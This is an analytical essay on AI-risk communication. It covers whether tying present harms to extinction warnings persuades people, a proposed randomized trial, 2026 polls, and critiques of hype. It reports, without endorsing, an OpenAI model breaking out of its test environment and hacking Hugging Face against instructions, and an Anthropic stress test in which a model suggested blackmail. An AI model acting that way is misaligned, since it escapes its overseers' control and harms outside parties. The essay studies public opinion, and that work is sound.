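The July participants lacked an example of the kind of failure the speaker was predicting, such as a model attacking another company. A layoff isn't that kind of failure. Engagious says the script needed a "real world example of actual harm", but losing a job and being hurt by a chatbot as a child are also actual harms. On this reading, the audience reasoned sensibly, and the link worked in August because the example was relevant.

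A less flattering explanation is that any gripping story works better than a list of famous names. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* found an advantage for victims' stories. That finding doesn't apply exactly to the Hugging Face incident, where the victim was a company, but a story of machines breaking out and deceiving people is vivid enough without a human victim.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* is an essay by a technology founder new to AI safety, who is more hopeful about familiar harms. The founder bets that a parent who starts paying attention to AI companies may come to understand why nobody can reliably make such systems safe, and then see what that means elsewhere. Round 1 gives some reason to doubt that people take this step when the script leaves it to them. But Engagious reports no script that used a chatbot case to argue that companies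 can't control their models, so Round 1 doesn't rule out that people would take the step with help.

Engagious also did not test the incident without first mentioning jobs and children. Its recommended storyline opens with these familiar harms, but nobody knows whether they make the message more effective. A campaigner with thirty seconds on the radio therefore can't tell whether to spend fifteen of them on layoffs.

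### An experiment that would isolate the link

To find out whether linking works, researchers would have to assign people at random to one of five groups.

| Group | What participants read |
|---|---|
| Present harm only | An account of a present harm, then a passage on an unrelated subject |
| Catastrophe only | A warning about loss of control, then the unrelated passage |
| Both, unlinked | The harm and the warning, with a neutral sentence between them |
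| Both, linked | The same harm and warning, with a short argument for why the harm makes the catastrophe more likely |
| Control | Unrelated passages only |

All five texts should be about the same length, because a longer text can be more persuasive or more boring. The "unlinked" and "linked" texts would differ only in the few sentences that connect the harm to catastrophe, so if the linked text raised more concern about catastrophe, the argument would be the likely reason. If the two raised concern equally, and more than the warning alone, mentioning a present harm would help even without the argument. If people who read only about the harm became more worried about catastrophe, their concern would have carried over without anyone suggesting a link.

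The linked text could also do worse than the warning alone. In an experiment by Genschel and colleagues, climate messages did worse when they included a second threat.

The control group has to read something, because the choice of comparison can greatly change the measured effect. In *The As-If Machine*, the exercise on science funding made the risk feel 0.80 standard deviations closer than using the same tool to write about an unrelated subject, such as meeting a celebrity. That is more than twice its advantage over an expert's story.

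Researchers would then measure concern about present harms, concern about catastrophe, support for policies on catastrophic risk, and whether people think warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated. For the last of these, they could ask readers whether the text exaggerated. But the control group has read no warning, so everyone should also rate a general statement such as "People who warn of an AI catastrophe are exaggerating." A message might persuade people that the danger is real and still make them think worse of those who talk about it, and researchers would miss this if they asked only about concern.

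A message's effect on policy support is harder to measure because support is already so high. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), published eight days before OpenAI disclosed the incident, 89% of 1,690 American adults backed compulsory disclosure of safety-test results, and the same share backed independent review of the most powerful systems, so a message could raise either figure by at most 11 points. There is more room for change on questions that involve a trade-off, such as whether people would accept a year's delay to useful new products so that the government could test them first. In the *As-If Machine* team's first experiment, answers to two attitude questions barely changed. Partly to avoid a similar ceiling, the team used seven sliders from 0 to 100 in its second experiment and asked about importance, spending priorities and willingness to oppose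 cuts.

The researchers should ask every question twice, once right after participants read the message and again some weeks later, because horror in a focus group may not last until the following month. The second survey should look unrelated to the first and begin with an open question, to measure salience as well as concern.

### The closest trials of 2026

No published trial from 2026 appears to have compared a linked message with an unlinked one. The closest is Social Change Lab's British trial. In ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*, the Lab describes testing 11 arguments, ranging from environmental damage and algorithmic bias to surveillance and extinction. These were competing arguments about separate harms, and the Lab reports no message that linked one harm to another. The trial therefore provides useful evidence for the "harm only" and "catastrophe only" groups,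 but none for the two groups that combine them. The Lab had planned eight groups but spread 3,467 people over 11 arguments, so the groups averaged at most about 315 people, enough to detect a difference of 0.22 standard deviations.

Two other trials tested whether bringing a distant danger closer changes policy views, though neither concerned AI risk. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) compared two kinds of narrative message about climate change with a factual report, among 1,654 people. Neither narrative significantly changed support for climate policy or willingness to donate, and support did not rise significantly for any of the eight individual policies. If the three groups were equal in size, the study could reliably detect only effects above about 0.17 standard deviations. In *The As-If Machine*, the effect on attitudes to science funding was 0.10 compared with unrelated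 writing, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.24. With about 340 people in each group, the trial was too small to distinguish no effect from one large enough to be useful to a campaigner.

### How many people it would take

Turning the formula around gives the number of people needed in each group, where *d* is the difference in standard deviations:

people in each group = 2 × (2.8 ÷ *d*)²

Detecting a small effect of 0.1 standard deviations takes 1,568 people in each group. On a yes-or-no question that about half the public supports, an effect of that size is five percentage points. If three in ten people fail to return for the follow-up, researchers have to start with 2,240 in each group (1,568 ÷ 0.7).

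| Smallest effect of interest | Needed at follow-up, per group | Recruited, per group | Recruited, five groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 392 | 560 | 2,800 |
| 0.1 | 1,568 | 2,240 | 11,200 |
| 0.05 | 6,272 | 8,960 | 44,800 |

A trial needs four times as many people to detect an effect half as large. The linked and unlinked texts share most of their words, so the difference between their effects is probably small to begin with, and it may shrink over several weeks. A trial large enough to detect a difference of 0.1 on the first day could easily miss what remains a month later.

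Asking people for their views some days before they read anything would reduce the number of recruits needed. If their answers before and after correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier answers removes about half of the random variation (0.7² = 0.49), so roughly 5,700 recruits would give the same precision as 11,200 without the adjustment. People might guess what the study is about, which is a reason to mix the early questions in with others.

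Engagious's results suggest testing both layoffs and the Hugging Face incident, which seem to differ greatly as evidence for catastrophe. A trial that used only layoffs might lead researchers to conclude that linking fails when a different example would have succeeded. Testing both would be expensive, because it would require two versions of each group that reads about a harm, plus the catastrophe-only and control groups. That makes eight groups and 17,920 recruits to detect an effect of 0.1.

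Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the proposal for Social Change Lab's study, estimated that recruiting about 1,600 people would cost $13,175, or roughly $8 each. At that price, recruitment for the five-group trial would cost about $92,000, not including payments for the follow-up. The Lab's whole budget, including six months' salary for a lead researcher, was $52,750.

A major news event could spoil even a large trial. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". According to Lichtenberg, his resignation drew more than 100 million views within days. If something similar happened between the two surveys, the control group would show how far opinion had moved without the researchers' texts. But the other groups would also have seen a warning much more prominent than those texts, and any difference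 the texts made might be impossible to detect.

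## What real incidents, news and polls show

News events can interfere with a controlled trial, but they reach far more people than any researcher can recruit. The news was full of extinction warnings in the spring of 2023 and of reports of a teenager's suicide in August 2025. In 2026 an AI model escaped its test environment and a researcher resigned in public. Records of searches, grants, laws and public opinion from those periods give some idea of how people and institutions responded. But exposure to the news was not random, so every change in these records has more than one possible cause.

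### What extinction coverage displaced in 2023

The critics' complaint in 2023 was mostly about where institutions direct their money and attention. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, warned that October that ranking hypothetical dangers above existing harms would draw funding and lawmakers' attention away from the existing harms. Blake Richards and three co-authors had explained in the magazine *Noema* how this could happen. They argued that institutions have finite attention and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it. Present harms could therefore get less attention even if no individual became less concerned about them.

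Late in 2023, an AI governance researcher looked for signs of this in policy, web searches, social media and grants. The researcher admitted to agreeing more with those who worry about extinction than with their critics.

The policy record was mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, announced at the end of October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement, and Buolamwini herself called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on workers' rights, deepfakes and privacy between June and November, although introducing a bill takes little effort and doesn't show where Congress spent its time. The AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November fits the critics' account better. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers said that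 existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. A critic could reply that sending present harms to meetings that get less attention is exactly how institutional distraction works.

The researcher used Google search data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics, after allowing for interest in AI generally. Ten of the 14 effects were indistinguishable from zero. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for "copyright" fell by about 0.3 and searches for "AI ethics" by about 0.1, while searches for two critics of the extinction warnings, Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, rose by 0.4 and 0.3. Perhaps the dispute made its participants better known without drawing much attention to the issues they wanted people to discuss, but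 four results out of 14 are too few to rely on.

The estimates also assume that only interest in AI drives both kinds of search, which the researcher conceded is false. Lawsuits over training data, for instance, affect searches for copyright, and their timing is independent of interest in AI.

Grants are closer to what the critics feared losing. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three, so the yearly amount rose from about $114,000 to $443,000. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Alex Hanna works, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. On 1 November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. But foundations take months to decide on a grant, so they may have settled some of these before the extinction statement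 appeared in May 2023.

None of this evidence shows what would have happened without the extinction coverage. ChatGPT had increased interest in everything to do with AI, so money for work on bias could have risen a great deal and still have risen less than it otherwise would have. The figures do rule out the strongest version of the complaint, that funders and lawmakers dropped present harms within the year. To detect a subtler loss, someone would have to compare otherwise similar legislatures or funders that gave different amounts of attention to extinction.

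The researcher also doubted the common claim that nobody accuses climate campaigners of distracting from smaller problems, because the few environmentalists who care mainly about issues such as habitat loss do complain that climate change takes up the attention.

Present harms remained a political issue when extinction warnings returned to the news in 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that data centers featured prominently in major races before the midterm elections, in the same weeks that AI executives were calling for a slowdown.

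### Searches after the death of Adam Raine

Trippenbach and colleagues use search data to show that a present harm can interest people in AI policy when warnings of extinction cannot. Searches for "AI regulation" rose with the news stories about suicide in late August 2025, while searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low.

The low search figure for "AI extinction" is slight evidence that the story of a chatbot and a teenager's death didn't lead many people to think about catastrophe, since some of them would probably have searched for it. This fits Engagious's July groups, in which familiar harms didn't make catastrophe believable. But the phrase is narrow, and a frightened parent is more likely to search "is ChatGPT safe" or "will AI kill us", which the figure doesn't include.

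Search interest in the spring of 2023 can look like a surge on one chart and flat on another because the charts use different scales. Data of this kind usually come from Google Trends, which shows a term's share of all searches rather than the number of searches, and sets the highest point on the chart to 100. A spike in August 2025 therefore pushes every earlier month towards the bottom, and "near zero" in 2023 may mean only that interest was small compared with the spike. The 2023 analysis instead measured each topic against its own average, which makes a rise from very few searches to slightly more look like a surge.

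Searches also don't measure worry. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI, in years when hardly anyone searched for "AI extinction". A person who types "AI regulation" may want stricter laws, or may be researching an essay. Around the same time, political committees were forming to elect legislators who opposed AI regulation, and news about them could have prompted the same search. The timing makes the suicide stories the most plausible cause of those searches, but it doesn't rule out the others.

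The spike, whatever its cause, did not make AI a leading political issue. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, nine months after the Raine story, only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues, although 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

Jain adds that 25% thought AI would probably end the human race but did not name it as a top issue. That leaves about 2% who thought so and did name it, or roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, about 4 in 73 named AI, or one in 18. So people who expected extinction were only slightly more likely than others to treat AI as a political priority, and the difference could be due to rounding. A campaign that persuades people of the danger may therefore do little to make it a higher political priority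 for them.

### Polls before and after the events of 2026

The Hugging Face incident became public on 21 July 2026. In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay asking the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and that Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed it. President Trump played down the fears.

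The polls that followed found widespread concern about AI. Public First questioned 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called the risk almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate. News reports rounded the 63% total up to two-thirds. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), updated on 18 September, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

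That 73% is 28 points higher than the 45% that YouGov (2026) had found among 1,099 citizens between 31 March and 2 April, but the two polls asked different questions. YouGov asked how concerned people were, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Quinnipiac asked about a system that could potentially threaten human survival, a much weaker claim that more people can agree to worry about. YouGov also let people answer "not sure", and 18% did, whereas 98% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave an opinion. Because of these differences, the polls can't show how much of the gap reflects a rise in the fear of extinction.

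People who say they are "concerned" about extinction may think it is likely, or may think it is very unlikely but would be terrible. This may be part of the reason 45% were concerned in YouGov's April poll but only 27% in Jain's June poll thought extinction likely.

Even a well-worded question can give odd answers. YouGov also asked whether people were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were. Since AI is a technology, this figure should be at least as high as the one for AI, but it was slightly lower. Sampling error could explain the difference.

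Questions that pollsters have repeated are a better guide, but they are few. Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI are rare. The main repeated questions with figures from 2026 are these:

| Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race, all adults (YouGov) | 43% (Nov 2023), 36% (Nov–Dec 2024) | 45% (Mar–Apr 2026) |
| The same, liberals (YouGov) | 42% (2023) | 61% (2026) |
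| The same, conservatives (YouGov) | 45% (2023) | 44% (2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University) | 55% (Mar 2026) | 53% (Sept 2026) |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| Angry about AI (Rutgers University) | 19% (late 2024) | 30% (Aug 2026) |

YouGov's polls give reason not to read too much into one change. YouGov (2023) found that 43% of 1,989 adults were concerned about extinction in November 2023. A year later MarketingProfs reported 36% in a YouGov sample of 1,110, and by April 2026 the figure had risen to 45%. YouGov gives a margin of error of 3.8 points for the April poll, so the margin for the difference between two polls of that size is about 5.4 (3.8 × √2). The nine-point rise is larger than that, and it came before any AI model had attacked another company, so a similar rise after July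 would be hard to attribute to the incident.

Only the Quinnipiac question was asked both shortly before and shortly after the two events. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans expected AI to harm them in their daily lives in March, 11 points more than in April 2025. After the model's escape, the resignation and the executives' appeal, the share was 53%. It had risen sharply over an ordinary year, but it hardly changed during the half-year that included these events. The distraction hypothesis would predict a clear fall, since extinction was widely covered in the news. If concern about the large risk carried over to everyday ones, the share should have risen. Neither change is visible, although the two effects could have cancelled out.

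That question concerns daily life, so it can't show whether fear of catastrophe grew. The best evidence on that is YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, which shows that the whole increase in worry since 2023 is among liberals. Their 19-point rise is too large to be chance, but it covers three years, and some of it may have happened before July. The Politico poll also shows a political gap, with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Trump's seeing at least a moderate risk. The gap is wider in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll for The Economist on 18–21 September, in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Conservatives may have followed the president, who dismissed the warnings. In Britain, too, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried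 about the impact of AI* describes growing worry around a week of such warnings.

Some polls that look like reactions to the events were conducted before them. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026), published on 20 October, reports that AI entered the top ten in Chapman University's annual survey of fears for the first time. AI "harming the political process" ranked third, just behind another world war, and AI "hurting the economy" ranked seventh. But Chapman collected the data in the spring. The questions also seem to have changed. The AI item in Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) was about AI replacing people in the workforce, which frightened 49.2% of respondents, so AI's rise in the ranking may partly reflect the change in questions.

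The increase in anger is hard to date for a different reason. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports a rise from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. The August figure came weeks after the Hugging Face incident and before Coxon resigned, so the resignation can't explain the rise. But the rise could be due to the incident, layoffs, data centers or twenty months of chatbot stories. It still matters to campaigners, because anger was the only emotion that predicted action in Social Change Lab's trial.

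Pew Research Center (2026) last asked whether people were more concerned than excited about AI on 22–28 June, just before the incident. Its series shows how quickly opinion can settle. The share who were more concerned jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the first year of ChatGPT and the year of the extinction statement, and has stayed within two points of that since. The chatbot suicides of 2025 produced no obvious change. The next round will use the same wording, so it will be a fairer test of whether the summer of 2026 changed opinion than any of the September polls.

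In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. The poll came two months after the Hugging Face incident, in which a model acted on its own. The result agrees with the American ranking of messages, in which weapons of mass destruction placed above extinction. It also suggests that speakers who use the incident to warn of machines escaping control are not describing what most listeners already fear.

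### Whether the same people worry about both

A linking message assumes that people who worry about present harms are a promising audience for a warning about catastrophe. To check this, a pollster has to ask the same people about both and publish how the answers overlap. Separate totals give only a range. In YouGov's April poll, 81% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned about misleading deepfakes and 45% about the end of the human race. Those figures add up to 126%, so at least 26% were concerned about both, and at most 45% were. If the two worries were unrelated, the overlap would be about 36% (81% of 45%).

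| Possible result of AI | Concerned | Smallest possible overlap with extinction | Overlap if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading deepfakes | 81% | 26% | 36% |
| Less human oversight of decisions | 80% | 25% | 36% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 76% | 21% | 34% |
| Worse mental health problems | 72% | 17% | 32% |
| Reinforcement of social biases | 65% | 10% | 29% |

The table counts people who answered "not sure" as unconcerned. Even if all of the 45% who worried about extinction were among the 81% who worried about deepfakes, at least 44% of people worried about deepfakes did not say they worried about extinction. The gap is wider for strong concern, with 63% very concerned about deepfakes and 18% about extinction, so at least seven in ten of those very concerned about deepfakes were not very concerned about extinction.

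The October Associated Press-NORC poll reported by Ortutay and Sanders comes closer to showing agreement. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting the workforce, so at least six in ten must have wanted both. But people can support human control of AI without having catastrophe in mind, and they can want the government to guard against a danger that worries them only a little. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the reporters that his main concern was jobs, including his own. He described self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night, which could happen without AI escaping human control.

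Concern about present-day AI harms and concern about catastrophic risk have tended to rise and fall together, though not always. During 2025, YouGov found that concern about extinction rose and concern about several specific harms rose slightly, while the share of workers who expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry fell.

Even if a poll found that people worried about deepfakes were more likely than others to worry about extinction, that would not show that the first worry caused the second, because some people worry about most things. In an earlier YouGov poll on nine possible causes of human extinction, including nuclear weapons and an alien invasion, one in ten Americans were concerned about all nine and 17% about none.

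An invented example shows how far that can go. Suppose 40% of people are worriers, of whom 95% are concerned about deepfakes and 75% about extinction. Among everyone else, 72% are concerned about deepfakes and 25% about extinction. These figures give the same totals as YouGov's, 81% and 45%. Suppose also that the two worries are unrelated within each group. Across the whole public, 48% of those concerned about deepfakes would still fear extinction, compared with 30% of those who are not. A campaigner who saw this gap might try to make calm people worry about deepfakes, but in this example that would not make any of them more concerned about extinction.

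Politics could produce the same pattern. A liberal who distrusts both Trump and the technology companies might become more worried about both jobs and extinction, without either worry causing the other. But age, sex and party seem to explain only part of the pattern. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking studied 16 worries about AI and found that people's characteristics accounted for just 8% of the differences in overall concern, with no significant effect of political alignment. That study came before the gap in the September 2026 polls.

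Experience with AI may also affect how much people worry about it, but the direction is unclear. In the earlier YouGov poll, 63% of people who often used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Chapman's 2026 survey, however, found that heavy users worry less about AI. The surveys measured different fears in different years, and someone who uses a chatbot daily may fear future AI systems without worrying about the chatbot.

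Worry about catastrophe can also increase worry about present harms, as may have happened in the first of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. Researchers could learn which worry came first by interviewing the same people repeatedly, as Evensen and colleagues did with Britons before and during the pandemic. They still wouldn't know what caused the worries, because a single week's news can raise both.

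## When the link is taken for hype

People can worry about both lost jobs and extinction and still distrust a speaker who moves from one to the other. Critics use the word "hype" for three separate charges against such messages. Some say that talk of catastrophe advertises the power of AI companies' products, some that campaigners talk about whichever harm polls best, and others that speakers use a real harm to make a speculative one seem credible. Each charge needs its own answer, because an executive may be guilty of salesmanship when a campaigner isn't, and a campaigner who sincerely fears both risks may still reason badly from one to the other.

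### Warnings as advertising

AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* compares AI executives with tobacco executives. AlgorithmWatch, which reports on automated decision-making in Europe, doubts that the executives secretly agreed on a strategy. It thinks they more likely saw how well the story of existential risk worked and kept promoting it. It also thinks politicians and journalists found the story easier to relate to than statistical bias. It describes a politician who cited a warning from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, praised American companies' voluntary rules seconds later, and pushed to water down the European Union's AI Act a few months after that.

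Even a sincere warning can advertise a product. The British science writer Philip Ball makes this argument in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). He accepts that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that month, was truly worried. But a technology that could wipe out civilisation must be very powerful, so Ball thinks alarm may become "a kind of salesmanship" whatever the motive. A month later, he went further in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, arguing that technology companies had spent years cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose inventions ordinary people can't understand, and now seemed to believe it themselves.

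Sincerity doesn't rebut that argument, but Ball's history counts against part of it. The industry didn't invent the story of catastrophic AI risk, though it may now decide who gets to tell it. Ball traces the warnings to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and to the physicist Stephen Hawking. Neither man had AI products to sell, and OpenAI wasn't founded until the end of 2015.

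Some warnings also contain claims that would be strange in an advertisement. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, supported Coxon, saying that the odds of extinction within a decade are above 10% and that Anthropic has no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune counts Coxon's departure as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from the leading laboratories since 2023. People who resign give up a salary, which suggests they believe what they say, though not that they are right. Ball complains that nobody asked Hubinger how he reached his estimate.

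Executives who stay in their jobs invite more suspicion. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, accuses big AI companies of calling AI dangerous to block free, open-source competitors. One way to judge a warning is to look at the remedy proposed with it. A rule that only a rich laboratory can afford to follow would help that laboratory. A slowdown of the kind that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk have called for would hold back their own companies to some extent, although an agreed slowdown might also protect the leading companies from those trying to catch up.

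Campaigners outside the companies have a simpler answer to the charge of hype. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety practices, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* that advocates are not raising the alarm to help AI laboratories. But he also saw a real risk that many in the movement are too close to the companies and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them. Speakers who use executives' statements as evidence attract the same suspicion as the executives, and in Engagious's July groups such statements failed to convince conservatives.

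### Choosing the harm that tests best

Ng's 2026 letter, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, mainly criticises campaigners. Ng says he respects the honesty of people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI. He expects a flood of arguments about warfare and the environment because those did well in a British test. He compares the likely result to what happened with nuclear power, which he says oil companies taught the public to fear, leading to millions of deaths from air pollution.

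Ng learned of the British test from *AI Panic*, the newsletter of the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has made the same complaint for longer. Ben's Bites summarises an earlier article in which Weiss-Blatt described message tests by two groups, the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory. In those tests, the phrase "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats. Weiss-Blatt (2026) adds in *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on existential risk, gave the Center for Humane Technology $500,000 for work that included "messaging cohesion" among people concerned about that risk.

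People who test these messages say they need to because concern alone doesn't lead to action. Social Change Lab's proposal on Manifund describes a "mobilization gap" in which polls show majorities worried about AI, yet there are no mass demonstrations and few people press their representatives. Charities and health departments also test their messages. It isn't deceptive to choose which true statement to say first or to use words an audience understands.

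Ng offers a fair standard for telling the difference: whether a group's position is consistent, or whether it promotes whatever might sway the public at a given moment. Outsiders can often check this. A group that fears loss of control has a good claim to raise the issue of chatbots and children if it has worked on it for years, but not to raise water if it never mentioned the subject until the British trial ranked environmental harm first.

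A message test measures how persuasive a claim is, and false claims can be persuasive. Ng says the public already thinks data centers are far worse for the environment than they are. Weiss-Blatt cites figures for Maricopa County, Arizona, where data centers used about 905 million gallons of water in a year and golf courses used 29 billion, about 32 times as much. This comparison doesn't show whether a data center strains a particular town's water supply, and water use is only part of the environmental impact. But a campaigner who chooses which harms to mention by test scores alone won't take such figures into account.

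Alarming titles attract more viewers to online videos. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told an audience in Berkeley that his video about an Anthropic experiment, in which a chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail, flopped at first. He then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The detail was real, but he chose it because more people would click.

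### What Blue Rose Research asked

The harshest criticism of message testing in 2026 was about jobs rather than extinction. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* is a slide deck that draws on several surveys, the main one covering 6,594 Americans on 11 March. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, responded with *Polling as Propaganda*. Some of its criticisms hold up better than others when checked against the slides.

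| ITIF's criticism | The original slides |
|---|---|
| The deck is a Democratic messaging document | The final chart sorts over 1,000 videos by topic and by how much each raised support for Democrats |
| Blue Rose tested the false claim that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years | The claim comes from an example advertisement and is not a survey result. The slide cites no source for it and gives no separate result for that advertisement |
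| Questions forced a choice between workers and company profits | They did, and 58% chose workers against 20%. But ITIF's quotation leaves out the attractive half of the other option, that America would outcompete the rest of the world |
| The deck leads with the 69% who think an AI smarter than humans would be mostly harmful, and buries an even split between optimists and pessimists (44% to 41%) | Both figures are on the same slide, and the opening summary uses neither. A third figure there, which ITIF leaves out, has 18% optimistic and 39% pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society |
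| Talk of a "rigged" economy primed people, and 64% then agreed | The 64% comes from a survey three months earlier, in which people could also answer that things are "mostly fair" |

ITIF is right about the most serious point. The slide's claim that "AI is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" implies that someone has made this forecast, but the slide cites no source. ITIF says mainstream economic estimates are nowhere near that figure, though it concedes that the public's anxieties about AI and work are real.

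Another result, which ITIF doesn't mention, shows how much the wording matters. In the March survey, 52% of people were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job in the next year, and 56% that they or a relative would lose one *because of AI*. Losing a job to AI is one way of losing a job, so the second danger can't be more likely than the first. With a sample this large, chance is unlikely to explain a four-point gap. Naming a frightening cause seems to increase worry, and a campaigner who doesn't know this could mistake the effect of the question's wording for public opinion.

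Blue Rose advises Democrats to attach a weaker issue to a stronger one, much as some safety campaigners do, although it tested no message about extinction. AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, despite rising more than any other in the past year, and Blue Rose recommends talking about it as part of the cost of living. Campaigners on catastrophic risk who use the job-loss message will also face the 75% problem.

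### Using a real harm to support a speculative one

When CNN asked Coxon to explain how AI could cause human extinction, he pointed to the OpenAI model that had hacked into Hugging Face against its makers' instructions. Ball thinks the interviewer should have replied, "so that's it?" Anyone could have told that story without inside knowledge, and it leaves out most of the steps between a break-in and extinction.

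Engineers had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who says the operators could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention, and who concludes that OpenAI lacked proper security. Ball also criticises coverage that says the model "went rogue", because this wording shifts responsibility from the company to the machine.

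Weiss-Blatt finds the same fault in *The AI Doc*, a documentary released in March 2026. Its director asks whether anyone taught an Anthropic model to blackmail a fictional employee. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies how AI can evade human control, answers that the model learned this on its own. Weiss-Blatt replies that Anthropic's researchers put heavy pressure on the model and tried hundreds of prompts to get that result.

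Engineers design stress tests to make things fail, so the pressure doesn't make the result worthless, but it does make the phrase "on its own" misleading. The Hugging Face incident, which came after Weiss-Blatt's review, is harder to dismiss in this way because OpenAI wasn't trying to make the model attack another company. Mitchell's explanation weakens the argument that nobody could have stopped the model, but it strengthens the argument that a leading company can be careless with a dangerous system. A message built on that second argument puts the responsibility where Ball wants it.

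Critics mostly object that the argument leaves out the steps between present harms and catastrophe. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down 1,943 conclusions from guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into their premises. About three-quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one unstated premise, and speakers left about a third of their causal claims unstated. On extinction, optimists and pessimists rarely disagreed about current facts. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agreed about the present state of the technology but disagreed about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from failures.

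A present harm is a current fact, so it can't by itself settle a dispute of this kind. Koçak and colleagues also paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and asked whether one person could hold both. On extinction, 82% of the pairs were incompatible, compared with 37% on jobs and 26% on human relationships. A speaker who goes from layoffs to extinction therefore moves from a subject where opposing views can often both be true to one where they seldom can. These figures describe guests on one podcast, and human coders checked the models' work for only thirty of them. Still, they suggest that a speaker should state the forecast that connects the harm to the catastrophe, since that is the part opponents reject.

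### The objection from people who fear extinction

Some people who take extinction risk from AI seriously dislike messages that link it to present-day harms. A common argument in their online discussions is that a campaigner who leads with jobs or children is hiding the real concern. Polls already show many voters willing to consider extinction, so there is little to gain by hiding it. Much could be lost if lawmakers respond only with rules for today's chatbots, such as a ban on giving medical advice, which would do nothing about a system that escapes control.

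The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Ladish introduces himself to strangers in bars and airports as an AI researcher and tells them, "I think we might all die." He finds that they usually want to hear more. Other parts of the movement are less direct. Safety groups have begun paying online creators, and the videos they back don't always mention the most dire forecasts. One sponsored episode, on Hank Green's science channel, has 1.8 million views. Green says he leans towards thinking it "silly" to expect AI to kill us.

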